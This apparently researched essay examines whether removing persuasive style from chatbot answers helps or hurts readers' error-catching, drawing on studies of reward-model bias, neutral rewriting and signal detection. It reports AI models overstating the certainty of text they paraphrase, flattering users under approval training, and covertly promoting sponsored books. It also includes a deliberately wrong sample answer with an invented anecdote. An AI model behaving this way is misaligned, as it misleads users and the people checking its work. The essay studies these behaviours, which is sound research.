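# Stripping persuasive style from AI model outputs, and what users lose by it

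## Why models are asked to write neutrally, and the argument against it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can state the same claim warmly or coldly, at length or briefly, with "definitely" or with "I think". Persuasive style is wording that makes a claim more believable without adding evidence for it. Some users, developers and safety researchers want less of it and ask models for neutral prose, the flat, impersonal wording of an encyclopedia. Stripping an answer means removing its persuasive style while trying to leave its claims unchanged.

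Supporters of neutral writing hope that removing persuasive style will lead readers to judge a claim by its content. Critics suspect that the style also helps readers notice when something is wrong, and that people who check the work of AI systems will miss more errors without it.

### How training on approval shapes style

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. Developers then turn this base model into an assistant through post-training. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people read pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score answers, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score higher. If confident or charming wording sways the raters, the reward model learns to score it higher, even if nobody asked them to favor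 it.

Even a small tilt in the score can matter. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the model that this training aims at:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, R is the score, and β is a setting that keeps the trained model close to the starting one. Suppose two answers make the same claim, but one is worded more confidently and the reward model scores it higher by b. Under the formula, training multiplies the odds of the confident answer relative to the other by exp(b/β). With β at 0.02, the value Lamparth and colleagues used in an experiment, a b of 0.02 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and a b of 0.1 by about 148. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but they move the model toward it.

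The tilt looks modest in the human choices themselves. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines a public set of such choices from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and reports that the preferred answers were somewhat longer and had slightly more positive tones, such as joy and love.

Reward models show a stronger bias, at least against expressions of doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models by putting the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before otherwise identical answers. When both versions were wrong, all five models tended to score the direct one higher. When the hedge came before a correct answer, the models' accuracy at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones fell by 22.6% on average.

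Reward models favor length less consistently than is often assumed. Fein and colleagues also compared short correct solutions to school math problems, averaging about 171 words, with padded ones of about 477. An older reward model favored the padded solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against wordiness, penalized padding, sometimes so heavily that they scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

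The evidence on warmth is thinner. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) mentions a preference for assertive and upbeat wording only as a possible confound in its own measurements. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often pick a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one, but it relies on earlier work rather than a new experiment. The best-known case is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 after accepting, according to The Independent, that its "overly flattering" tone could be dangerous for some users.

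Post-training as a whole changes how models write. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings to continue, and kept only continuations of similar length. Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations and 98.5% of the post-trained models'. But approval is only one part of post-training, and Anand and colleagues count hedging among the marks of the resulting style, along with polish and affirming phrases. Approval tends to make models bolder, but in the experiment of Lamparth and colleagues, ordinary RLHF did not change the model's stated confidence.

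### Three ways of stripping

One reason to want plainer answers is that wording can steer people without false statements. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots were instructed to promote sponsored books. They used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for those books than for the others, while fabrication was only 3 points more frequent. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), safety researchers Levy, Yang and Pelrine also propose rewriting AI messages to staff in neutral language.

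The easiest way to remove persuasive style from a model's answers is to ask for a neutral tone. ChatGPT has settings for this, described in OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. Turning warmth down gives an "emotionally neutral" tone, and turning enthusiasm down gives a calmer and more objective one. In both cases the model is supposed to keep its answers as long and complete as before. OpenAI added these controls in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can also choose a base style, such as "Efficient", which OpenAI describes as concise and plain. Anthropic is removing Claude's ready-made Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles, according to its *Styles are moving to skills*. Users who want a particular tone can write it into their standing instructions or save it as a "skill", a stored style they switch on when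 needed.

A second model can also neutralize the style of a text after the first has written it. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes such a system, though it was built for consumer protection, not for chatbot answers. One component finds emotionally charged text. Another, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, replaces sensational words with neutral ones and is instructed to preserve every fact, name and number and to add no opinions. In one mode it also adds a sentence of background. The designers acknowledge that rewriting may distort the meaning, so they check the rewrite against the original for similarity and contradictions.

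Those checks can miss omissions, because a rewrite can leave something out without contradicting the original. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) gives an example from human essays on self-driving cars, where a model's revision removed the mention of the drawbacks. The model had not been asked for neutral prose, and the revisions raised positive sentiment by 37 to 54%. The example is evidence about how faithfully models rewrite, but only weak evidence about neutral rewriting in particular.

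The most thorough way to remove persuasive style is to train the model not to produce it. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) tried this in *When Agents Persuade* with propaganda, which relies heavily on persuasive style. They built one detector to classify whole articles as propaganda or not, and others to find particular techniques, such as loaded language, name-calling and appeals to fear. Then they made pairs of articles on the same thesis, one propagandistic and one plain, and used them to train Meta's Llama 3.1 in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate only the plain articles. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the plain article relative to the propagandistic one. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines imitation and comparison in one process. Afterwards, they asked every version to write propaganda on 250 theses not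 used in training.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles the detector classed as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

Two people who read 50 of the ORPO articles without knowing their origin agreed with the detector almost every time. Instructing a model to avoid propaganda had worked far less well than ORPO training. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given a standing instruction to be a factual assistant and avoid propaganda, still produced it in 99% of cases when the user asked for it. This does not show that ChatGPT's settings fail, because refusing a user's request for propaganda is a harder test than writing neutrally for a user who wants a neutral tone.

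Jose and colleagues measured rhetoric, not its effect on readers, and their detectors had trouble telling whether a strong word was used to persuade or to report. The detectors flagged a report that sugar prices were "languishing at multi-year lows" as loaded language, and a factual passage about earthquake risk as an appeal to fear. A model that learns to avoid what these detectors flag may also avoid some plain reporting.

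Training carries another risk, which Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated on a small Llama model. When they penalized length during RLHF, the answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its multiple-choice results held steady. Without the penalty, neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy appeared. They attribute this to features such as length and confidence going together in the reward, so that discouraging one can lead the model to rely more on another. They looked at 30 published attempts to remove such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule the problem out.

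### The argument against stripping

The case against stripping persuasive style applies even to a method that does exactly what its designers want.

1. Stripping removes more than ornament.
2. What it removes carries information about whether the answer is true.
3. Readers profit from that information.
4. Nothing left in the answer, or put in its place, makes up for the loss.

Therefore readers of stripped text catch fewer errors.

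Hedges are the easiest illustration of the first premise. A rewrite that turns "probably yes" into "yes" changes what the answer claims. An OpenAI help page gives sample replies to a user who wonders whether they are overthinking an unanswered message. In the Friendly, Candid and Professional samples, the answer is "probably" yes. In the Efficient sample, it is that no conclusion is possible without more data. These samples are showpieces, and the Efficient advice is arguably better, but it still differs from the advice in the other three.

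An invented example shows how the second and third premises work together. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges 10 of the wrong ones and 8 of the right ones. A reader with time to check 18 answers picks the hedged ones and finds 10 errors. Without the hedges, the reader has to pick 18 at random and finds 3.6 errors on average. The hedge is a cue, a feature that a reader takes as a sign that an answer is true or false. It helps this reader find errors because it occurs more often in wrong answers and the reader acts on it. If either condition failed, removing the hedges would not reduce the number of errors the reader finds.

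The way developers train models gives some reason to doubt the second premise. If a reward model penalizes hedges on right and wrong answers alike, the trained model will hedge less everywhere. The remaining hedges can still be informative. Suppose the penalty is the same for right and wrong answers and multiplies the odds of a direct answer over a hedged one by ten. By the formula above, the model in the example would now hedge about two of its 20 wrong answers and one of its right ones. A hedge would be a better sign of error than before, but most of the other wrong answers would be worded as confidently as the correct ones, so stripping the hedges would remove much less information.

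Developers can do more about the fourth premise than about the others. Readers can still compare the claims in a stripped answer with each other and with what they already know. The answer may also include sources, and OpenAI lists occasional citations as a feature of its Efficient style. Developers could also replace the lost hedges with a stated probability. A defender of the premise would have to argue that readers won't check the sources or that the stated probabilities will be unreliable.

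The opposing argument starts from the same facts about training but concludes that style misleads readers more than it helps them, so removing it improves their judgment. Training on human approval favors wording that persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and some experiments suggest that it makes evaluators more likely to accept wrong answers. On this view, readers respond to the wrong parts of style or respond in the wrong direction.

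The same arithmetic can also support stripping. Suppose the model sounds sure of itself in 15 of its 20 wrong answers and hedges 30 of its 80 right ones. A reader who still checks the 35 hedged answers finds 5 errors, while 35 random checks would find 7 on average, so stripping the hedges now helps that reader. A seller may even make hedges misleading on purpose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the chatbots attached caveats and warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones. A reader who took those hedges for honest doubt would have been misled, because they marked the absence of a sponsor. The same chatbots also gave the unsponsored books flat, perfunctory descriptions, so neutral prose is not necessarily free of influence.

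Someone on this side can accept the first two premises and still reject the third, because information in a text doesn't help a reader who misreads it. The two arguments may also concern different words. Hedges might help readers while warmth misleads them. If so, a setting that removes only the warmth would help people catch more errors, while a rewrite that also removes the hedges would leave them catching fewer.

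## What persuasive style is, and whether it can be removed without changing the content

The first premise of the argument against stripping is that rewriting text in neutral prose removes more than ornament. Testing this requires a way to tell ornament from content. If persuasive style adds no evidence, a writer should be able to change it without changing the claim or the evidence. Anything that cannot be changed without changing the claim is content.

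*Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) measures the strength of a research paper's rhetoric separately from its substance. It treats a text as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the paper's substance and on a single number for the strength of its rhetoric. Bold wording in a finished text can come from strong results or from an author who likes bold wording, so Qiu and colleagues held the substance fixed. They extracted the methods and results of 8,485 machine-learning papers and had a language model write 30 abstracts for each, in voices ranging from cautious to visionary. A model then compared the real abstract with each of the 30 and picked the one that made stronger claims. A real abstract that is picked in most of these comparisons is boldly worded relative to its results.

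Style and content are hard to separate. Qiu and colleagues define a weaker style partly as one that specifies prerequisites and emphasizes limitations. Under that definition, deleting a sentence that says a method works only on small data sets makes the style stronger, but it also removes information about the method.

Training a system to separate style from content automatically has not gone well either. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes an attempt to split news headlines into content and style parts. The split was poor because the "style" part mostly captured the headline's grammatical structure.

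### Six features and what hangs on them

The main features of persuasive style are warmth, emotional or loaded words, jargon, length and elaboration, narrative detail, and expressed confidence. Removing some of these changes the content much more than removing others.

Warmth is the part of persuasive style that carries the least content. "Great question", for example, contains no information about the answer. But changing only the tone of a judgment is harder than it looks. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between tone and judgment with two replies to someone who likes a bad poem. The kind reply shows understanding and then mentions "important flaws", while the dismissive one calls the poem bad. Both replies are negative, but they differ in content as well as tone, because a poem with important flaws may still be decent.

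Loaded words often praise or blame without giving a reason. In *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility*, König and Jucks (2020) wrote two versions of a forum post about a drug study, one of which called the study "magnificent" and its execution "excellent". A reader of the other version learns just as much about what the researchers did. In other sentences, the loaded word is the fact being reported. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that models flagged a Wikipedia sentence as biased because it contained the word "hypocrite". The sentence accurately reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, and without the word readers would not know what the advertisement said.

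Jargon is ornament when an everyday word means exactly the same thing. "Heart attack" can replace "myocardial infarction" at no cost. "Important" cannot replace "statistically significant", because a result can be statistically significant and too small to matter. (How readers react to jargon is a separate question, and a later section takes it up.)

Whether shortening a text changes its content depends on which words are cut. Repetition can go, but models that shorten a text also tend to drop exceptions and conditions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models produced broader conclusions than the originals even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and three did so in 26 to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were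 nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people.

An anecdote is weak evidence, but its names, dates and places give a reader something to check. If a person argues from experience and an editor cuts the experience, only an assertion remains. But a chatbot has no experience of its own, so any story it tells is either borrowed or made up.

Expressed confidence, which includes hedges such as "may" and boosters such as "definitely", is the hardest feature to remove without changing the content. Some hedges are only polite. "Perhaps you could apologize" usually means that the person should apologize, and Isley and colleagues count hedging as one sign of a receptive tone. But most hedges in factual answers are part of the claim, so removing "may" from "coffee may cause headaches" can make a reasonable claim unreasonable.

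Deleting both hedges and boosters changes hedged sentences much more than boosted ones. A plain "causes" is nearly as firm as "definitely causes" but much firmer than "may cause", so removing "definitely" barely changes the claim, while removing "may" turns it into a new one. Prompts for neutral rewriting can leave it unclear whether hedges should be removed. One prompt, printed in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026), calls for a simple, neutral style without figurative language, emotional tone or "persuasive elements". It contains no instruction to keep the original degree of certainty, and it leaves open whether "probably" counts as a persuasive element.

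### A wrong answer, stripped step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether cracking their knuckles is bad for them, and the chatbot gives this invented answer:

> It's lovely that you're taking care of your hands! Cracking your knuckles definitely causes arthritis, probably within ten years. Each crack is a vicious attack on the joint, because synovial cavitation abrades the articular cartilage. Doctors ask every arthritis patient about the habit. I once treated a pianist who cracked only the knuckles of his left hand, and by sixty he had arthritis in both.

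The answer is wrong, because researchers have not found more arthritis in people who crack their knuckles. It contains all six features, and an editor can remove them one at a time.

| Feature | What the editor does | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Deletes the first sentence | Nothing about knuckles |
| Loaded words | Changes "is a vicious attack on" to "damages" | An exaggeration that might have raised doubts |
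| Jargon | Changes the mechanism to "a gas bubble in the joint fluid wears down the cartilage" | The technical terms, which a reader could have looked up |
| Narrative detail | Deletes the pianist | Two reasons to distrust the answer |
| Elaboration | Deletes the mechanism and the sentence about doctors | Two claims to check |
| Expressed confidence | Deletes "definitely" and "probably" | The difference between the main claim and a guess about timing |

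What remains is "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis within ten years."

The story about the pianist is the biggest loss. A chatbot has never treated anyone, so the story is a sign that the answer is partly made up. It also counts against the claim it is supposed to support, because the man got arthritis in the hand whose knuckles he didn't crack. The sentence about doctors is useful too, since anyone with arthritis whose doctor never mentioned knuckles has a reason to be suspicious.

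Some steps don't hurt the reader. Removing the warmth takes away nothing the reader needs, and putting the mechanism into plain words makes it easier to question, because readers can then notice that it is hard to see how a bubble would wear anything down. Some readers would also be better off without the pianist, because someone who is moved by the story and misses the detail about the hands will believe the answer more.

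The last step makes the answer factually worse. The original presented the ten years as only fairly certain, but the stripped version states them without qualification. Because this example was written to contain clues, it can only show what stripping might remove. Experiments are needed to measure how often real rewrites remove such things.

### What happens when models rewrite text

The most direct evidence concerns hedges. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change a sentence's certainty when rewording it. They gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models paraphrased both kinds, rewrote the scientific sentences as if for *The New York Times*, and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether each rewrite or its original expressed more certainty,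 without being told which was which.

| Task | Rewrites that changed the certainty, lowest to highest of five models |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing a scientific finding | 37.5–64.0% |
| Rewriting a scientific finding as news | 44.3–75.3% |
| Paraphrasing a radiology sentence | 24.3–38.3% |
| Simplifying a radiology sentence for a patient | 12.5–26.8% |

Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often. In one case, a radiology report mentioned a lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, and the paraphrase gave the disease as the explanation. Llama 3.3 was an exception on radiology sentences, lowering their certainty more often than it raised it. Four of the five models changed certainty less often when simplifying for patients than when paraphrasing, so simpler wording does not have to remove hedges.

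Belem and colleagues also tested whole documents, on tasks that included summarizing. In academic abstracts, 15 to 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. They had not validated this version of the measurement against human judgments, so the figures are more tentative than those for single sentences.

Larger models also changed the certainty of the text they rewrote. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 56% of its news rewrites, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but the full-size GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in the medical sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five successive paraphrases.

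Instructing the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the certainty unchanged reduced the average share of distorted paraphrases from 51% to 40%. Increases and decreases in certainty were then about equally common, so the paraphrases no longer leaned toward certainty overall. But a reader of any single answer still doesn't know whether its hedges match the original.

These percentages include slight shifts as well as large ones, and people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. When 129 people judged a sample of the pairs, their agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's judgments matched the group average better than a typical individual's did, so the measurement is about as good as it can be when people disagree this much. None of the tasks was to write neutral prose, but the models often changed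 the certainty even though they were supposed to keep the meaning. A prompt that also tells them to remove persuasive wording may make them more likely to delete hedges.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested neutral rewriting. They took 200 sentences that Wikipedia editors had corrected for bias and had GPT-4 correct the originals under four sets of instructions. On average, the model removed 79% of the words the editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had also removed. It added about eight words per sentence, while the editors added between one and two. In one case, the editor deleted only "unfortunately", while the model rewrote much of the sentence. The GPT-4 version was from early 2024, and current models may well be better at following instructions to make minimal edits.

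The best example in that work is a sentence saying that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. A Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", while GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" under one set of instructions and "provides services" under another. All three edits were attempts at neutrality, but they make different claims. The human editor's claim is the strongest because the edit removed the hedge "can".

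Ashkinaze and colleagues also showed 147 people pairs of rewrites, one by the model and one by an editor. Participants thought the model's version was more neutral about 70% of the time. The researchers also asked whether each rewrite had removed information, leaving aside changes that made it more neutral. Participants said yes in about 40% of cases, both for the model and for the editors, who were experienced and making small corrections.

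Light editing can even reverse an argument. In an example from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, a student wrote in an essay that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps" America was not ready. Claude Haiku was asked only to fix the grammar, but it changed the first claim to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also removed the "perhaps" and kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed from the reason given.

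The same work reports a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a model. Among those who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without access. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model, which weakens the evidence that the model caused the difference. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

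A text can also take a neutral position without using neutral wording. When models edited the essays on self-driving cars, they cut pronouns by 31 to 56% even when asked for minimal edits, and often removed personal examples. But they also used more positive and more negative words. The edited essays were less personal and more emotional, which is far from what people who ask for neutral prose want. Rewriting can add loaded words to a text that had none. In an older experiment, *RATE* (2024), a model changed the sentiment of some texts and then changed it back. A plain question about folding clothes to the same size ended up with the phrase "annoyingly the same size".

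Isley and colleagues provide the best evidence that style can be changed without changing the content. They used comments from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite comments that blamed the asker, instructing it to engage more kindly with the asker's point of view but keep the verdict. The rewrites scored much higher on a measure of receptiveness, and a second model judged that 97.9% of them kept the verdict.

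This result is compatible with the one from Belem and colleagues, because the two checks measured different things. The check on the Reddit comments was for whether the verdict on who was to blame stayed the same. A mild "you were in the wrong" counted as the same verdict as a firm one, and changes in hedging didn't matter. A rewrite that turned "you were wrong" into "I think you were a little wrong" could pass that check, but Belem and colleagues would count it as a distortion. When models change the tone of a short text, they seem able to keep its main conclusion, but much less able to keep the strength of that conclusion.

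The effect on content also depends on when the model changes its tone. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash shifted their judgments in the asker's favor when Isley and colleagues told them to answer more receptively, but their judgments hardly moved when they wrote an answer first and then rewrote it in a more receptive tone. If the same holds for removing warmth, neutralizing a finished answer would be less likely to change its judgment than asking for a neutral answer from the start.

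Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite thousands of chatbot answers in a warmer tone while preserving their meaning. Five models trained on the rewrites had error rates on factual and medical questions that were 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the originals. Three of the models were also trained separately on "cold" rewrites, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these versions ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals. This is encouraging for people who want to train warmth out of a model, but the study does not settle what happens to hedges, because it measured whether the answers were right and not how sure they sounded.

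Overall, the first premise looks solid for hedges and for limiting details, and weak for warmth.

### Neutral prose as a style of its own

Many scholars would reject the premise that removing persuasive style leaves neutral prose. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model's output always reflects a position, shaped by its training data, its raters' choices and its developer's instructions. Presenting that output as if it came from no position is what the feminist philosopher Donna Haraway called the "god trick". Murray-Rust and colleagues add that people already give language models more credibility than the models deserve.

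If flat, impersonal wording makes a claim more believable, then it is persuasive style by the definition used here, and stripping replaces one persuasive style with another. There is some evidence that flat wording has this effect. König and Jucks had 242 German students read one of the versions of their post about the drug study. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the neutral version's message 3.75 for credibility, compared with 3.24 for the version full of praise, and they thought the neutral version's author was less manipulative. But they were no more likely to agree that the drug worked. The praise was also so heavy that the neutral version may have scored higher only because the praise put readers off.

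It is also unclear what wording would count as neutral. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) defines a neutral text as one that, among other things, presents viewpoints in proportion and does not state contested claims as facts. Changing a text's tone cannot make it neutral in this sense if the original leaves out a viewpoint. When four language models rated encyclopedia texts for neutrality, all four gave the same score in only 34% of cases for Wikipedia and 14% for Grokipedia, a rival encyclopedia written by AI. Their scores were usually within a point of each other, so their standards of neutrality were roughly similar but differed in the details.

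*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) uses different standards of neutrality for different kinds of request. If a user asks for the case for one side, writing it counts as neutral and refusing does not. An answer fails the standard if it uses talk of "nuance" to hide that it is one-sided, so on this view careful-sounding prose can be as slanted as any other kind.

A supporter of stripping can accept most of this. Even if neutral prose lends some authority to whatever it states, using the same style for every answer gives that authority to true and false answers alike, and no claim gains an advantage from more charming wording. This is a fair reply to the charge that stripping is biased, but it is less reassuring for someone trying to catch errors, because false answers gain authority too.

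### Turning a feature down or removing it

A developer could also reduce a feature of style to an ordinary level instead of removing it, an option not considered above. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, argues for this using a small but familiar habit of chatbots. Epanorthosis is a rhetorical figure in which speakers correct what they have just said, often replacing it with something grander, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation."

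Boggia counted how often Claude models and human writers used the emphatic kind of this figure of speech. In speeches, the models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the models used it less than people did, 1.3 times compared with 8.2. In encyclopedic prose there was almost no difference. The samples were small, and neither gap would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. But if the pattern is real, the models' problem is using the figure in the wrong places, and a general ban would make their informal answers even less like human ones.

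A ban would also remove corrections that matter. "He was running, or rather, walking briskly" uses the same figure, but the second half changes the facts. Boggia therefore wants models to match the human rate for each kind of writing. To test this, Boggia trained a small add-on for an open model, Qwen2.5, to write Italian without the figure, and then varied the add-on's strength. With the add-on off, the model's argumentative essays contained 51.3 cases per 10,000 words. At three-quarters strength they contained 12.3, close to the human rate of about 12, and at full strength they contained none. Speeches needed a different setting, because at half strength they contained none, while human speeches contained about 14. Boggia did not measure whether the add-on changed the content, so it is unknown whether the corrections that disappeared were the empty ones.

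Matching how often people use a figure of speech is a sensible aim, and the same approach might work for warmth or loaded words, but it works less well for hedges. A model that is right more often than people should hedge less often, and where the hedges are matters more than how many there are. A model could write "probably" as often as a careful scientist and still put it in the wrong sentences.

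## How to measure what a reader loses

If people believe a chatbot less after someone strips its answers of persuasive style, they may have become better at judging the answers or only more suspicious. Suspicion leads them to reject true answers as well as false ones. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, distinguishes trust from appropriate reliance, which means being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

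### Two readers

Signal detection theory distinguishes a reader who judges answers well from one who is suspicious of all of them. It starts from the hit rate H, which is the share of true answers the reader accepts, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of false answers the reader accepts.

The theory assumes that every answer strikes the reader as more or less plausible, and that the reader accepts it if its plausibility is above some threshold. True answers seem more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap. If plausibility follows a bell curve in each group and the curves are equally wide, H and F reveal both how far apart the curves are and where the threshold lies. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

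d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. Because a bell curve is thin at the ends, the step in z from 90% to 99% (1.04) is larger than from 50% to 59% (0.23).

The distance d′ measures discrimination and is 0 for a reader who can't tell true answers from false ones. The position of the threshold, c, measures response bias and is negative for readers who lean toward accepting answers and positive for those who lean toward rejecting them. Some studies of error checking count rejecting a false answer as the hit, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged.

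Suppose two readers each judge 80 true answers and 20 false ones.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted (H) | 90% | 70% |
| False answers accepted (F) | 60% | 40% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.77 | −0.14 |
| Falsehoods accepted | 12 | 8 |
| Truths rejected | 8 | 24 |
| Correct judgments out of 100 | 80 | 68 |

Reader B is worse than Reader A at telling true from false. B may look more careful because B accepts four fewer falsehoods, but B does so only by rejecting 16 more truths.

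The number of correct judgments can mislead too. Someone who accepts all 100 answers without reading them also gets 80 right, but has a d′ of 0. If half the answers were false, as in many experiments, A and B would both get 65% right.

Which reader does better also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a falsehood does k times as much harm as rejecting a truth, the total harm is 12k + 8 for A and 8k + 24 for B. A does better when k is below 4, and B does better when k is above 4. If k is 10, as it might be for advice about drug doses, the totals are 128 for A and 104 for B.

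But B does better at high stakes only because B has a stricter threshold, and A could adopt one too. If A accepted only 40% of false answers, the theory predicts that A would still accept 78% of true ones, compared with B's 70%. A might need only a warning about the stakes, while B needs better information or a better way of using it. If stripping persuasive style only made readers more suspicious, a warning label could do the same without removing anything from the answer.

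Discrimination and bias can change separately in practice. Factory inspectors catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because their bias changes, as Stanislaw and Todorov explain. The remedies that help these inspectors would fail if they had become worse at seeing the faults. Bad News, an online game that teaches players about manipulation by letting them run a fake news outlet, also seems to change mainly bias. According to *Re-examining the bad news game*, a reanalysis of the experiments on it found that, in all but two cases, the game made players readier to reject headlines but no better at telling true ones from false ones. Hurrying people, by contrast, made them worse at discriminating, which lowered their accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6% in the experiment reported in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*.

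AI models that check other models' work can become more suspicious too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the user's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account of how carefully the assistant had supposedly checked them, which added no evidence. When the checkers could not see which restaurant each review was about, a detailed account lowered their accuracy from 80% to 70%. They caught at least 99% of the errors with or without the account, but it raised the share of correct recommendations they rejected from 39% to 60%. Chen and colleagues calculate that the extra strictness would be worthwhile only if missing an error were about 15 times as bad as rejecting a correct recommendation.

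They attribute the whole drop in accuracy to bias because d′ did not fall. That may be right, but d′ is hard to estimate when a checker catches nearly every error. A 100% hit rate has an infinite z-score, so analysts have to adjust it before calculating d′, and the result depends partly on the adjustment.

### Scoring a cue without a threshold

Researchers can avoid the problem of thresholds by having people or a program rate how suspicious each answer is. They can then calculate the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen error is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The curve plots H against F as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, AUROC can be calculated from d′, and would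 be 0.77 for reader A and 0.71 for reader B.

The AUROC can also measure how informative a single cue is, without any reader. The invented model hedged 10 of its 20 wrong answers and 8 of its 80 right ones. If we pick one wrong and one right answer at random, the chance that only the wrong one has a hedge is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. In half of all pairs, both answers have a hedge or neither does, and each of these ties counts as half, which adds 0.25. The hedge therefore has an AUROC of 0.70. If an editor deletes all the hedges, the AUROC falls to 0.5.

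*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot test in which GPT-5.4-mini judged whether people or AI models had written German chat messages. Its confidence ratings had an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.34, depending on the prompt. An AUROC below 0.5 means that, when a human message was compared with an AI message, the model usually rated the human one as more likely to be AI-written. A general bias toward answering "human" could not explain this, because it would affect all the messages equally. The model must have treated at least some signs of AI writing as signs of human writing.

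Two cues with the same AUROC can differ in usefulness. Suppose 8 of the 20 wrong answers contain an impossible date, such as February 30, and none of the right ones do. This cue also has an AUROC of 0.70. A person with time to check 8 answers will find 8 errors by checking the ones with impossible dates, but only 4.4 on average by checking hedged answers. With time for 18 checks, the person will find 10 errors by checking the hedged answers, and about 9.3 on average by checking the 8 answers with impossible dates and 10 others at random.

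### Brunswik's lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed the lens model to explain why some judgments are accurate and others are not. Readers usually can't see whether an answer is true, so they judge it by cues such as hedges, length or sources. Their judgments will be accurate only if these cues predict whether answers are true and readers weight each cue according to how well it does so.

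Researchers test this by fitting two regressions on the same set of cues, one that predicts whether each answer is true and one that predicts the reader's judgment of it. The lens equation combines the results:

r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

- r_a, achievement, is the correlation between the reader's judgments and the truth.
- R_e, predictability, is how well the cues predict the truth when the regression weights them as well as it can.
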